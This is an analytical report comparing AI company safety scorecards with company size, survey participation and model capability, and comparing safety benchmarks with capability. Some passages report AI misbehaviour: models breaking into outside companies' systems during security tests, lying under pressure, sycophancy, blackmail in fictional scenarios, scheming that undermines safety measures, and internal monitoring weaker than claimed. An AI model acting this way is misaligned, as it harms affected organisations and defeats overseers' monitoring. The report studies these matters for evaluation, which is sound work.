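The table compares overall scores with company size and model capability. The sizes are rough bands, because private companies publish few figures and their valuations change quickly. "Whole company" is based on the number of employees, including the parent's. "AI business" is a judgement of the size of the company's AI operations. For the two leaders, AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026) cites a *Financial Times* report that annualized revenue in July was $65 billion at Anthropic and over $40 billion at OpenAI. The capability scores are from Stanford's institute for human-centered AI (Stanford HAI, 2026), which took them from Arena, a website where people vote on which of two models gave the better answer.

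| Company | Safety score | Answered survey | Whole company | AI business | Arena score, March 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | Yes | Medium | Large | 1,503 |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | Yes | Medium | Large | 1,481 |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | Yes | Large | Large | 1,494 |
| Meta | 1.32 | Yes | Large | Medium | – |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | Yes | Small | Small | – |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | No | Large | Medium | 1,449 |
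| xAI | 0.65 | No | Medium | Medium | 1,495 |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | No | Small | Small | 1,424 |
| Mistral | 0.33 | No | Small | Small | – |

A rank correlation measures how well two orderings agree, so rough bands are enough to calculate one. The correlation between safety score and size is 0.47 when size is measured for the whole company and 0.84 when it is measured for the AI business alone. With nine companies, a correlation must reach about 0.70 to be statistically significant, so only the correlation with the size of the AI business is significant.

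The second result is fragile, though. If xAI and Google DeepMind trade places in the AI business column, the correlation drops to 0.63. The first result doesn't rule out an effect. If the true correlation were 0.4, as it is for LSEG's scores, a sample of nine would detect it less than one time in five.

Which of the two measures to use depends on why size might matter. If large companies score well because they can afford staff to write policies and fill in questionnaires, the parent's size should count. Meta and Alibaba can easily afford such staff, but they score 1.32 and 0.87. The three companies in the large band average 1.40, and the other six average 1.21. If xAI also counts as large because it owns the social network X, the large companies average 1.21 and the others 1.32. Most of the 0.47 comes from the three small companies, which all score below 0.9.

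A large parent company can also lower a company's grade, because having more businesses creates more chances for controversy, as it does in ESG ratings. Reviewers criticized Google DeepMind over Google's lobbying, Meta over a $375 million jury finding on children's safety, and Alibaba Cloud over retaliation against someone who had reported a sexual assault.

Safety scores correlate slightly more strongly with capability than with the size of the parent company. Among the six companies with an Arena score, the rank correlation between Arena and safety scores is 0.60, below the threshold of about 0.89 for statistical significance with six companies. The exception is xAI, which has the second-highest Arena score and the second-lowest safety score of the six. Without xAI the correlation is 0.90, but with only five companies.

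Nationality complicates all of these comparisons. The three Chinese companies average 0.74, and the five with American owners average 1.78. Chinese law requires developers to carry out security assessments and register their algorithms with regulators, which produces little for outsiders to read. The Future of Life Institute explains these rules to its reviewers and suggests they may partly explain why Chinese companies make fewer voluntary commitments. A Chinese company could therefore do a fair amount of safety work and get little credit for it.

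### Companies that answered the survey

The five companies that answered the survey have an average score of 1.83, and the four that didn't average 0.58. Every company that answered scored higher than every company that didn't. Chance alone would produce this pattern once in 126 times, because there are 126 ways to choose five companies out of nine and only one of them picks the top five.

Only 0.01 points separate the companies that answered the survey from those that didn't. Z.ai answered and scored 0.88, while Alibaba Cloud didn't and scored 0.87. Under equal weights, going from an F to an A+ on the survey indicator would add 4.3/60, or 0.07 points, seven times that gap. Without credit for replying, Z.ai might well have scored below Alibaba Cloud. The odds of a split at least that strong arising by chance would then be 2 in 126, which is still low.

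Credit for replying to the survey can't explain a gap of 1.25 points. But the answers also give reviewers evidence for other indicators, especially on whistleblowing. Two governance indicators cover how open and how good a company's whistleblowing policy is. Under equal weights, going from an F to an A+ on both would add 0.36 points. Meta and Google DeepMind have not published a full whistleblowing policy, so the survey was a way for them to get credit for what they have.

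If extra evidence explained most of the gap, the gap should be large in governance and small in current harms, where most of the evidence comes from tests, news reports and lawsuits. The next table shows the average grade in each domain, calculated from the published letter grades.

| Domain | Five that answered | Four that didn't |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | 1.64 | 0.18 |
| Current harms | 1.82 | 0.60 |
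| Safety frameworks | 1.88 | 0.43 |
| Existential safety | 0.72 | 0.00 |
| Governance and accountability | 1.60 | 0.18 |
| Information sharing | 2.20 | 0.85 |

The gap in current harms is about 1.2 points, almost as large as the 1.4-point gap in governance. This supports the simplest rival explanation, that careful companies are also the ones that answer surveys. But the two groups overlap in current harms, where Alibaba Cloud's C- equals Z.ai's grade and is higher than Meta's D-. Reviewers may also have carried a good impression of a company from one domain to the next, like the rater effect that Berg and colleagues found among ESG raters.

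*AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025) reports that five of eight companies answered the survey for the Winter 2025 edition. By summer 2026 the number was still five, but Meta had started answering and xAI had stopped. Meta rose from sixth place to fourth, and xAI fell from fourth to seventh.

Changes in xAI's and Meta's grades partly fit the idea that survey responses affect grades. In the year after the Summer 2025 edition of the Future of Life Institute's index, xAI fell from C- to F in governance and from C+ to D in information sharing, two domains where survey answers matter a lot, but rose from F to D- in risk assessment. Over the same year, Meta's governance grade rose from D- to D+, while its grade for current harms fell.

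However, both companies changed in other ways that could explain their grades. Meta reorganized its AI leadership, published a more detailed safety framework and ran more tests. Reviewers of xAI cited reports that its Grok chatbot had produced sexual images of real people, including minors, and found no evidence of a meaningful safety team. The institute also changed the scorecard, adding indicators for safety incidents and military use and moving lobbying out of the governance domain. A company that is cutting back on safety may also stop answering surveys about it, so the timing doesn't show that not responding lowered xAI's grade.

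### Thirteen companies in the Foundation Model Transparency Index

The Foundation Model Transparency Index provides a slightly larger sample. It gives developers one point for each of 100 items they disclose well enough, such as the size of their training data or their rules for acceptable use. Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, asked 23 companies to submit reports covering all 100 items, and seven did. The researchers used public sources to write reports for six others that they considered too important to leave out. The two missing scores, for DeepSeek and Alibaba, are in Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025).

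| Company | Score | Who wrote the report | Main customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | 95 | Company | Businesses |
| Writer | 72 | Company | Businesses |
| AI21 Labs | 66 | Company | Businesses |
| Anthropic | 46 | Index team | Both |
| Google | 41 | Company | Both |
| Amazon | 39 | Company | Businesses |
| OpenAI | 35 | Company | Both |
| DeepSeek | 32 | Index team | Both |
| Meta | 31 | Company | Consumers |
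| Alibaba | 26 | Index team | Both |
| Mistral | 18 | Index team | Both |
| Midjourney | 14 | Index team | Consumers |
| xAI | 14 | Index team | Both |

Writer and AI21 Labs are far smaller than Google but disclose much more. Wan and colleagues report an average score of 46.4 for established technology companies and 35.6 for start-ups. The apparently modest size effect depends on how xAI is classified. The paper lists xAI as established, but the 46.4 matches the published scores only if xAI is left out. With xAI included, established companies average 41.0 and start-ups 40.4. Without IBM, the established average falls from 41.0 to 30.

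A company's customers matter more to its score than its size does. The four companies that sell mainly to businesses average 68, and the other nine average 29. A bank that builds a product on someone else's model takes on some of that model's risks, so it has reason to ask how the developer trained it, which most chatbot users never do.

Large and small developers also disclose different things. Wan and colleagues observe that smaller companies are more willing to explain how they build their models, while the big frontier developers put their greater resources into writing policies. This fits the two kinds of disclosure cost in the theory section, since policies cost a mostly fixed amount to write, while a leading developer's technical details are worth more to competitors. Google gives this as a reason for not publishing how much computing power it uses. A scorecard based mostly on policies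 will therefore tend to favour large companies, and one based on disclosures about training data and computing power may favour small ones.

The sample probably makes small companies look better than they are. Writer and AI21 Labs are in the index because they agreed to submit reports. A small company that expected a bad score could decline and usually get no score, as happened when Stability AI did not reply. Leading developers get a score whether or not they submit a report. The high scores of small companies in the index are therefore weak evidence about small AI companies in general.

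As with the safety index, companies that take part score higher. Those that wrote their own reports average 54 points, and the others average 25. Wan and colleagues offer two explanations: companies can include facts that outsiders couldn't have found, and companies that decline may be less open anyway. To check the second, they looked at six items that outsiders can always see for themselves, such as whether a company lets people download its model. Companies that wrote reports got 4.6 of these six points on average, and the others got 3.5. Writing a report can't have helped on these items, but the gap is still 18 percentage points, compared with 29 on the full index. More than half of the full gap would therefore reflect general openness if the six items were typical, but they probably aren't, since they are among the easiest to satisfy.

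Silent companies can also lose credit for things they have published. For the six companies without their own reports, the index team searched by hand and also used an AI agent. The agent found relevant information that the people had missed on an average of 13 of the 100 items per company. Companies could then dispute their first scores, but a company that ignores a rater's emails gives up that chance. The average company had gained almost 10 points by the end of this process.

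Nine companies have scores for both 2024 and 2025. All nine wrote their own reports in 2024, but Mistral and Anthropic did not in 2025. Mistral lost 37 points. Anthropic lost only 5, possibly because its staff still worked closely with the index team on corrections. The seven that kept writing reports lost less than 2 points on average, although Meta lost 29 and IBM gained 31. More than half of the items were new in 2025, so the scores for the two years are not directly comparable.

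Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025) concludes that disclosure depends mainly on how much each company chooses to prioritize it. The index scores fit that view better than they fit any explanation based on size. IBM got every point for disclosing how it built its model, while Midjourney and Mistral got none.

### Sixteen companies and their promises to the White House

Sixteen companies made voluntary safety commitments to the White House in 2023 and 2024. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) assesses whether they kept them, using 30 yes-or-no items based on the eight commitments. The researchers used only information that the companies had published themselves by the end of 2024, and gave a company zero for any item where they found no adequate public evidence.

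This penalises companies for non-disclosure, which is debatable because only one of the eight commitments was a promise to report anything publicly. The penalty matters most for the security of model weights, the files someone would need to copy a model. Eleven of the sixteen companies scored zero on that commitment. Some may have poor security, but others may have decided that describing their defences would help thieves.

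The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for developers of the most advanced models, all scored higher than the ten other companies. The members (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta) averaged 74.4 percent, and the others averaged 40.7 percent. The lowest member score was 66.7 percent, and the highest non-member score was 53.3 percent.

Large companies don't do consistently better within either group, although membership itself looks like a stand-in for size. Among the members, OpenAI and Anthropic average 82 percent and the four giants average 71. Among the rest, the six publicly traded companies average about 42 percent and the four start-ups 38. Apple came last of the sixteen with 13.3 percent, though it had signed only five months before the cut-off. Being at the frontier of AI seems to matter much more here than size.

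Wang and colleagues also found that companies that signed in the first round scored higher than those that signed in the second, 69.0 percent against 44.6 percent. This is almost the same as comparing members with non-members, since the first seven signatories were the six members plus Inflection, a start-up. Inflection scored 36.7 percent, like a typical non-member, which suggests that signing early did not raise the others' scores.

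Part of the gap comes from the scoring method. One of the 30 items is whether a company belongs to a forum that shares information about risks, and companies got that point largely for belonging to the Frontier Model Forum. The Forum also publishes guidance on meeting such commitments. Another scoring rule probably narrows the gap. The eight companies that make no image or audio models still got full marks on the four items about labelling such content, which are worth 13 percentage points. This mostly helps companies outside the Forum, because most Forum members do make such models.

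Even so, the study can't show that the Forum's members behave better. Journalists and governments have questioned the leading developers about these topics for years, so those developers have published more answers. Palantir or Salesforce might do the same internal testing but never have had a reason to describe it.

### Can the cost of reporting excuse silence?

The fixed reporting cost of $300,000 a year in the theory section could excuse a small company for not responding, but for Anthropic it would be less than a thousandth of one percent of revenue. Alibaba and xAI could also easily afford it. If cost were the main reason companies didn't respond, the argument that investors should treat missing information as bad news would apply almost fully to these three.

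A lack of resources doesn't seem to explain which companies respond, either. Z.ai answered the safety survey, while Alibaba, a far larger Chinese company, did not. Writer and AI21 Labs completed reports on 100 items for the Transparency Index within about six weeks, but Apple, Microsoft and Nvidia declined. One company that declined told Wan and colleagues that its team was too busy. Another said that it did not consider itself an AI developer, and a third said that this kind of transparency was not appropriate for a company that sells to businesses, although the three highest scorers all do.

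Companies can have better reasons than cost for withholding information. Publishing details of training data can help the other side in a copyright lawsuit, and publishing details of computing power can help competitors. These reasons apply much less to the safety survey, whose questions are mostly about whistleblowing rules, outside testing and safety teams. A company gives away few trade secrets by saying whether employees can report a safety problem anonymously.

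A company might also not respond because it distrusts the organization asking. The Future of Life Institute (2026) wants its index to create reputational pressure, and one of its indicators is whether a company has endorsed a call to prohibit the development of superintelligence. DeepSeek may not be free to choose whether to respond. The institute cites a Reuters report that Beijing told the company not to talk to the media without approval.

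Not answering the survey is a worse sign at a rich AI company than at a small manufacturer, but it doesn't justify assuming the worst on every item. It is reasonable to guess that the missing answers from Alibaba and xAI would have been mediocre or bad, but that guess is much less safe for DeepSeek.

### Who never gets a grade

The safety index covers the companies with the most capable public models, chosen partly from Arena's rankings on April 11, 2026, and includes at least one company each from North America, Europe and Asia. A company with no public model therefore can't get a bad grade. The Future of Life Institute left Safe Superintelligence out of the Summer 2025 edition because it hadn't released a model, although its stated aim is to build AI that surpasses people. The 2026 edition doesn't grade Amazon, Microsoft or Nvidia, although all three develop models.

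The choice of which companies to grade can also change the size effect, as wider coverage may have done at Refinitiv. If the institute added twenty small developers that had never published a safety framework or answered a survey, most would get an F, and the correlation between size and score would rise sharply.

The Transparency Index has the opposite problem, because most companies can decline to be scored. According to Stanford CRFM, 74 percent of the companies that the team contacted in 2024 agreed to submit a report, but only 30 percent did in 2025. Ten of the 23 companies contacted in 2025 have no score. Mistral and Microsoft both chose not to write a report that year. The index team still scored Mistral, which it considered important as a European developer, and gave it 18 out of 100. Microsoft got no score.

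## AI lab scorecards checked against each other and against private evidence

Three more scorecards can be compared with the AI Safety Index and the Transparency Index. They mostly rank AI companies in the same order, but they also mostly draw on the same company documents, so their agreement may not confirm that the order is right.

### Safety frameworks, extreme risks and the Seoul promises

SaferAI rates only companies' safety frameworks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scores twelve of them from 0 to 100 percent on each of 65 criteria, which come from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria are divided into four equally weighted dimensions: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them (such as with safeguards) and governance. Anthropic has the highest score, 34 percent, and Cohere, a Canadian start-up,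 has the lowest, 8 percent. The median is 18 percent.

SaferAI's first edition, in 2024, also counted research papers and reports on individual models. Stelling and colleagues dropped these partly because companies differ in how much they publish, which could favour larger ones. This removes one source of size bias, but others may remain. The three lowest scores belong to Magic, Naver and Cohere, whose AI businesses are small compared with the leaders'. Some criteria give credit for an internal audit function or an executive risk officer, which a start-up is unlikely to have. Whether it is unfair to mark a start-up down for lacking these depends on whether someone else there does the same job.

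A company can also raise its rating by drafting better commitments. One that matched the best commitment any rival had made on each criterion would score 51 percent, almost triple the median, before carrying out any of them. Stelling and colleagues disclose that SaferAI helped write the framework with which G42, an Emirati company, came third.

SaferAI still maintains its ratings, and the Future of Life Institute dates their latest update to July 2026. The scores above are older and cover a version of Anthropic's framework that the company replaced in February 2026.

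Zach Stein-Perlman produced AI Lab Watch (2025) on his own, scoring seven companies on what they do to prevent extreme harm. The heaviest of its seven weighted categories are risk assessment (27 percent) and preparing for models that scheme (21 percent). A scheming model fakes good behaviour and undermines safety measures to gain power. Stein-Perlman describes the scores and weights as largely judgement calls. The scores date from July 2025, and a year later the Future of Life Institute listed no update since September 2025.

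The third scorecard tracks a promise that sixteen companies made at the 2024 AI summit in Seoul to adopt policies for evaluating severe risks by February 10, 2025. The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog non-profit, gave them letter grades that month. Ten had failed to fulfil some part of the promise and six got an F, while Anthropic got the top grade, a B-. The project planned to update the tracker, but these grades are now old. For example, xAI published its final framework in August 2025. Four more companies signed after the summit, and twelve of the twenty have published a policy, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a review by the non-profit evaluator METR.

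### How well the scorecards agree

The table shows companies that at least two scorecards cover. A dash means no score.

| Company | AI Safety Index, summer 2026 (0 to 4.3) | SaferAI, 2025 (%) | AI Lab Watch, July 2025 (%) | Transparency Index, 2025 (0 to 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | 34 | 27 | 46 |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | 33 | 17 | 35 |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | 20 | 21 | 41 |
| Meta | 1.32 | 21 | 5 | 31 |
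| Alibaba | 0.87 | – | – | 26 |
| xAI | 0.65 | 16 | 3 | 14 |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | – | 1 | 32 |
| Mistral | 0.33 | – | – | 18 |
| Microsoft | – | 18 | 3 | – |
| Amazon | – | 18 | – | 39 |

Five companies have all four scores. Anthropic comes first among them and xAI last on every scorecard. The rank correlations between pairs of scorecards run from 0.7 to 1.0 and average 0.85. The average for six ESG raters is much lower, at 0.54, but they covered 924 companies, which are harder to put in order than five with such obvious differences.

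Three of the four scorecards also put the companies with the largest AI businesses (Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind) ahead of Meta and xAI. The exception is SaferAI, where Meta leads Google DeepMind by one point. As with ESG raters, the scorecards could agree because they share a bias toward larger companies.

### Google DeepMind and Meta

Google DeepMind leads Meta by 16 points on AI Lab Watch's scorecard but trails it by one point on SaferAI's. Because AI Lab Watch publishes its weights, we can break down the 16-point gap by category.

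| AI Lab Watch category | Google DeepMind (%) | Meta (%) | Weight (%) | Contribution to the gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | 29 | 1 | 27 | 7.6 |
| Boosting safety research | 56 | 28 | 14 | 3.9 |
| Planning | 26 | 0 | 6 | 1.6 |
| Scheming risk prevention | 8 | 2 | 21 | 1.3 |
| Risk information sharing | 13 | 0 | 8 | 1.0 |
| Preparing for extreme security | 5 | 0 | 12 | 0.6 |
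| Misuse prevention | 4 | 0 | 12 | 0.5 |

Google DeepMind scores higher than Meta in every category, so no choice of weights would have put Meta in front. The 3.9 points for research are scope divergence, since SaferAI doesn't count research. The 7.6 points for risk assessment are better described as measurement divergence. Both raters consider tests for dangerous capabilities, but Stein-Perlman looked at whether a company runs them, while SaferAI looks at what the company's framework commits it to. These two categories make up 70 percent of the gap.

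SaferAI's ranking of Meta above Google DeepMind is also easy to explain. Stelling and colleagues found that Meta's framework has more explicit commitments on modelling risks and on monitoring models after release, while Google DeepMind's relies more on phrases such as "may be updated if deemed necessary". The weights do matter here, because Google DeepMind is 7 points ahead on treating risks but behind on the other three dimensions. Raising the weight on treatment from 25 to 40 percent would put it back ahead of Meta.

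Which order is more useful depends on whether companies follow their written frameworks. Stelling and colleagues cite xAI, which released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a model card, the document in which developers usually report test results. xAI's framework, still a draft at the time, commits it to sharing its test results. SaferAI scores frameworks as written, so a broken commitment can earn the same credit as one that a company keeps. Conversely, a company with strong internal practices and a thin framework will score too low.

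IBM is a more extreme case. It came first on the Transparency Index with 95 out of 100 and signed the Seoul commitments, but it is not among the twelve companies whose frameworks SaferAI could rate. This is almost entirely scope divergence, since a company can earn points for disclosing what data its model learned from without saying which risks would make it stop. IBM could reply that it doesn't build the most capable models, so it has less need of such limits. A bank choosing a supplier might reasonably rely on the 95, but the score provides little information about catastrophic risk.

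### The scorecards share evidence and people

The AI Safety Index depends directly on two of the other scorecards. Its safety frameworks domain uses SaferAI's indicators and evidence, although the institute's own reviewers do the grading. The index's indicator for technical safety research builds on a list of papers that Stein-Perlman compiled for AI Lab Watch. If reviewers weight indicators equally, these parts make up about 21 percent (5/24) of the overall score.

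The overlap was closer in 2025. The Future of Life Institute's *Risk Identification* (2025) and its companion sheet, *Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025), show that the evidence reviewers received that summer included percentage scores on SaferAI's criteria. Meta scored higher than Anthropic on both sheets, 33 to 28 percent on the first and 36 to 26 percent on the second. The reviewers still gave Anthropic the better grade for its whole framework, which also covers treatment and governance, so they weren't simply copying those two results.

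But the borrowed evidence doesn't explain why the scorecards agree. The AI Safety Index would rank the same five companies in the same order without its safety frameworks and existential safety domains. The larger problem is that all the raters read what companies publish.

Suppose that 70 percent of companies with a good written policy follow it. A scorecard that grades the written policy gives all of them a good grade, whether or not they follow it. A second scorecard that grades the same policy can catch mistakes in the first, but after two good grades the chance that a company follows its policy is still 70 percent. Now suppose an inspector would catch half of the companies that don't follow their policies. If the inspector finds nothing wrong at a company, the chance that it follows its policy rises to 0.70 ÷ (0.70 + 0.30 × 0.5), or 82 percent.

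The raters also overlap. Stein-Perlman co-wrote a 2023 review with Ó hÉigeartaigh, Lannquist and colleagues, *Rapid review finds leading AI companies are not meeting UK Government best practice*, which scored six companies' written policies against 42 recommended practices. Microsoft tied for second place with 75 percent, and Meta came last with 48 percent. Two years later, Stein-Perlman's AI Lab Watch put Meta slightly ahead of Microsoft, 5 percent to 3 percent. Scorecards that share an author can therefore still rank companies differently. The 2023 review covered only the policies that companies had written at the British government's request, whereas most of Meta's later score came from its research.

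### Looking for a rater effect

A company's grades in different domains of the AI Safety Index move together, as they would if there were a rater effect. The table shows average correlations between domains, calculated from the published letter grades, for the seven companies in both the summer 2025 and summer 2026 editions. It lists current harms separately because that domain depends least on what companies write about themselves. The 2025 grades are from the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Report Summer 2025* (2025).

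| Average correlation | Summer 2025 | Summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Among the other five domains | 0.66 | 0.92 |
| Between current harms and the other five | 0.75 | 0.75 |

Only the 2026 column suggests that company documents, or reviewers' opinions of the companies that write them, make grades in the other five domains correlate. Part of the change from 2025 comes from governance, where xAI, Z.ai and DeepSeek all fell to an F, but the average correlation among the remaining four domains still rises from 0.73 to 0.92. With only seven companies, a few grades can move these figures a lot.

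High correlations between domains could also arise because a careful company is careful about most things. To distinguish this from the effect of reviewers' overall impressions, we would need to know whether a reviewer who is unusually generous to a company in one domain is also unusually generous to it in another. The institute publishes only average grades, and averaging doesn't remove an impression that the whole panel shares, such as that Anthropic is cautious. The institute could make the test possible by publishing each reviewer's grades without their name.

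SaferAI's scores allow a rough version of the test. One researcher did the initial scoring of risk identification, analysis and treatment, and another did governance. Across the twelve companies, the three dimensions scored by the same person have an average correlation of 0.67 with each other and 0.53 with governance. A rater effect would produce a difference in this direction. However, the 0.91 correlation between risk identification and risk analysis, which are closely related tasks, is enough to account for it. Two more researchers checked all the scores, which should have reduced any rater effect.

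### What METR saw inside Anthropic

Anthropic has the top score on three of the four scorecards in the table. It is also the company whose public claims METR has been able to compare with unpublished evidence.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, argues that the company's models pose a low risk of causing a catastrophe by pursuing aims their developers didn't intend (misalignment). The public version has a long appendix on how Anthropic monitors the work its models do inside the company, including tests of the monitoring and a list of its limitations. A rater would probably give Anthropic credit for that much detail.

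Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, assessed the internal version of the report for METR. They also thought the risk was probably low, mainly because the models weren't capable enough to do great harm, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. So a careful reader of the public report could have reached the right conclusion about risk and still overestimated the safeguards.

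This would barely change Anthropic's grade. Internal monitoring is one of four indicators in the existential safety domain, so under equal weights it makes up 1/24 of the AI Safety Index. Dropping from an A+ to an F on it would lower Anthropic's score by 0.18 points, less than half of its 0.38-point lead over OpenAI. But monitoring will matter more as models become more capable, since the main reason METR's reviewers gave for low risk will then no longer hold.

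A second review found a similar gap. In its public report, Anthropic said AI had sped up its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version added that a factor above 2 seemed plausible, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk was low but found it plausible that the models had crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold.

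The public can read that verdict but can't check much of the reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that publishing it could help other developers move faster. That may well be true, so the withheld evidence isn't necessarily embarrassing.

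Sometimes the company doesn't have the facts either. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the report, notes that Anthropic had only recently noticed an eleven-month gap in a classifier, an automated filter that guards against dangerous use. During those months, a rater could have read an accurate account of what Anthropic believed about the safeguard and still been wrong about the safeguard itself.

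In July, after searching about 141,000 transcripts, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its models had broken into outside companies' real systems during security tests. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), staff gathering material for METR then found a fourth incident in transcripts that the search had missed. A wider search of about 481 million transcripts found nothing else as serious.

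METR's misalignment review shows that a detailed public document can make safeguards look better than they are, even at Anthropic, which scores best for safety. One case can't show how often this happens or how large the error usually is. It also doesn't show that Anthropic ranks too high, because a similar review of xAI or DeepSeek might find something worse. A rater who marked down only Anthropic would be penalising it for letting METR look. A rater who counted incidents would also have marked Anthropic down for the fourth one, while a company that had never searched its transcripts would have had nothing to report.

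## Correlations between model safety benchmarks and model capability

For an AI model, the nearest equivalent of firm size is general capability, meaning how well it reasons, writes code and answers questions across many subjects. Capability rises with training compute, the amount of calculation used to train the model. If more capable models score better on safety tests regardless of what their developers do about safety, a scorecard based on those tests has the same problem as an ESG rating that favours large firms.

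### One capability score from twelve tests

Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, tested for this problem using 26 chat models, all much weaker than today's. The title is their word for presenting gains in capability as progress on safety, by analogy with greenwashing. They began with 12 capability benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions with a scoring rule, on subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense. They rescaled the scores on each benchmark to have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, then combined them:

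capability score = w₁ × (score on test 1) + … + w₁₂ × (score on test 12).

Principal component analysis sets the weights so that the combined score captures as much of the variation between models as possible. Here the score captured 71 percent of it, because a model that did well on one test usually did well on the others.

Ren and colleagues then calculated the rank correlation between this capability score and each safety benchmark, reversing scales where necessary so that higher always meant safer. They repeated this with training compute for the 21 models where they could estimate it, and the results were mostly similar. The capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 0.68 with each other, so a safety benchmark that correlates this strongly with capability is hard to distinguish from another capability test.

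| Safety benchmark | What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understands long texts (used in research on supervising AI) | 0.89 |
| ETHICS | Recognises everyday moral norms | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| BBQ, clear questions | Answers correctly when the text settles the matter | 0.77 |
| Chatbot Arena | Gives answers that users prefer | 0.62 |
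| Discrim-Eval | Treats demographic groups alike in decisions | 0.33 |
| BBQ, ambiguous questions | Doesn't fall back on stereotypes | −0.37 |
| TAP | Resists jailbreaks written by another AI | −0.43 |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoids harmful behaviour in text games | −0.50 |
| Sycophancy | Doesn't just repeat the user's opinion | −0.67 |
| WMDP, biology | Lacks knowledge useful for biological weapons | −0.88 |

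(A jailbreak is a prompt designed to get around a model's safeguards.)

Ren and colleagues concluded that around half of the safety benchmarks were closely tied to capability, but that share depends on what counts as a safety benchmark. They counted Chatbot Arena, a popularity vote that few people would expect to be independent of capability. The sample was also only 26 models, so a correlation of 0.3 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.1 to 0.6.

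Scores on benchmarks that test whether a model knows the right answer mostly rose with capability, while scores on several that test how it behaves fell. A model that can identify the ethical option in a quiz may still not choose it when playing a game.

The formula used to score a benchmark can also make the results correlate with capability. A model is well calibrated if it is right 70 percent of the time when it says it is 70 percent sure. Researchers often measure this with the Brier score, where lower is better. The score is the sum of a calibration error and a second term that shrinks as the model gets more answers right. Suppose one model is right 60 percent of the time and always says it is 60 percent sure. Its calibration error is 0, but its Brier score is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. A second model is right 90 percent of the time and always claims to be certain. Its calibration error is 0.1²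 = 0.01, but its Brier score is only 0.01 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.10, so it scores better despite being overconfident. Ren and colleagues found a correlation of 0.96 between accuracy and the Brier score, but only 0.20 between accuracy and the calibration error alone.

### Results on newer models

*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) tested 53 models on 56 benchmarks, 39 of them about safety. It grouped the benchmarks by topic and compared how each one ranked the models. Ethics benchmarks again ranked models much as capability tests did, while scores on privacy and unsafe behaviour benchmarks were strongly negatively correlated with capability. The findings held for models released before and after October 2024, so they aren't limited to the generation that Ren and colleagues studied.

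BBQ's accuracy score, which is meant to measure social bias, correlated more closely with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks. In one BBQ question, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model is asked who is strong. The right answer is that there isn't enough information to know. A model might answer "John" because it is biased or because it misreads the text, and the score doesn't distinguish between the two. Desai and colleagues note that BBQ accuracy is often the only bias result that companies report for new commercial models.

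Ren and colleagues also found that safety benchmarks on the same topic often disagreed. Benchmarks that used an AI model as the judge tended to resemble each other more than benchmarks on the same topic did, similar to the rater effect in ESG ratings. *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026) reanalysed their data and found that many of the benchmarks with little or no positive link to capability barely correlated with each other either, except for three jailbreak tests. So once the effect of capability is removed, there may be no single property of "safety" for the benchmarks to measure.

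Results from other studies differ on the direction of the link. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025), which tests whether pressure can make a model lie, found that across 27 models, those trained with more compute tended to be more factually accurate (a correlation of 0.87) but less honest (−0.60). *PropensityBench* (2025) reports a correlation of only about 0.10 between Arena scores and safety.

*Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) shows that correlations between benchmarks can mislead when few models are tested. The study tested up to 22 models on four benchmarks for agents (models that use tools to carry out tasks), and measured capability with two exams. With seven models, recognising harmless behaviour seemed to trade off against refusing harmful tasks, with a correlation of −0.64, but with 18 models the correlation was 0.02. A quarter of the random groups of seven drawn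 from those 18 had a correlation of at least 0.5 in either direction.

The rate at which models avoided blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios had a correlation with capability of −0.44 across 21 models and −0.16 across 40. For jailbreak resistance, the correlation was 0.08 across 21 models and 0.34 across 41. Neither change was statistically significant, so these results don't show that the relationship differs for newer models. But they suggest that establishing a general link between capability and safety requires far more than 20 models.

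### The benchmarks behind the AI Safety Index

The AI Safety Index uses four sets of model benchmarks as evidence in its current harms domain. The table gives the rank correlation between each set's average score and the March 2026 Arena scores, for the six companies that have both.

| Benchmark set | Contents | Correlation with Arena score |
|---|---|---|
| HELM Safety | Five tests, mostly of refusing harmful requests | 0.06 |
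| AIR-Bench | 5,694 harmful requests in 314 categories | −0.18 |
| TrustLLM | Over 30 datasets on truthfulness, safety, fairness, privacy, ethics and robustness | 0.27 |
| Center for AI Safety dashboard | Six tests of risky behaviour | 0.71 |

These correlations are rough. None is statistically significant with only six companies, and some of the models are newer than their company's Arena score.

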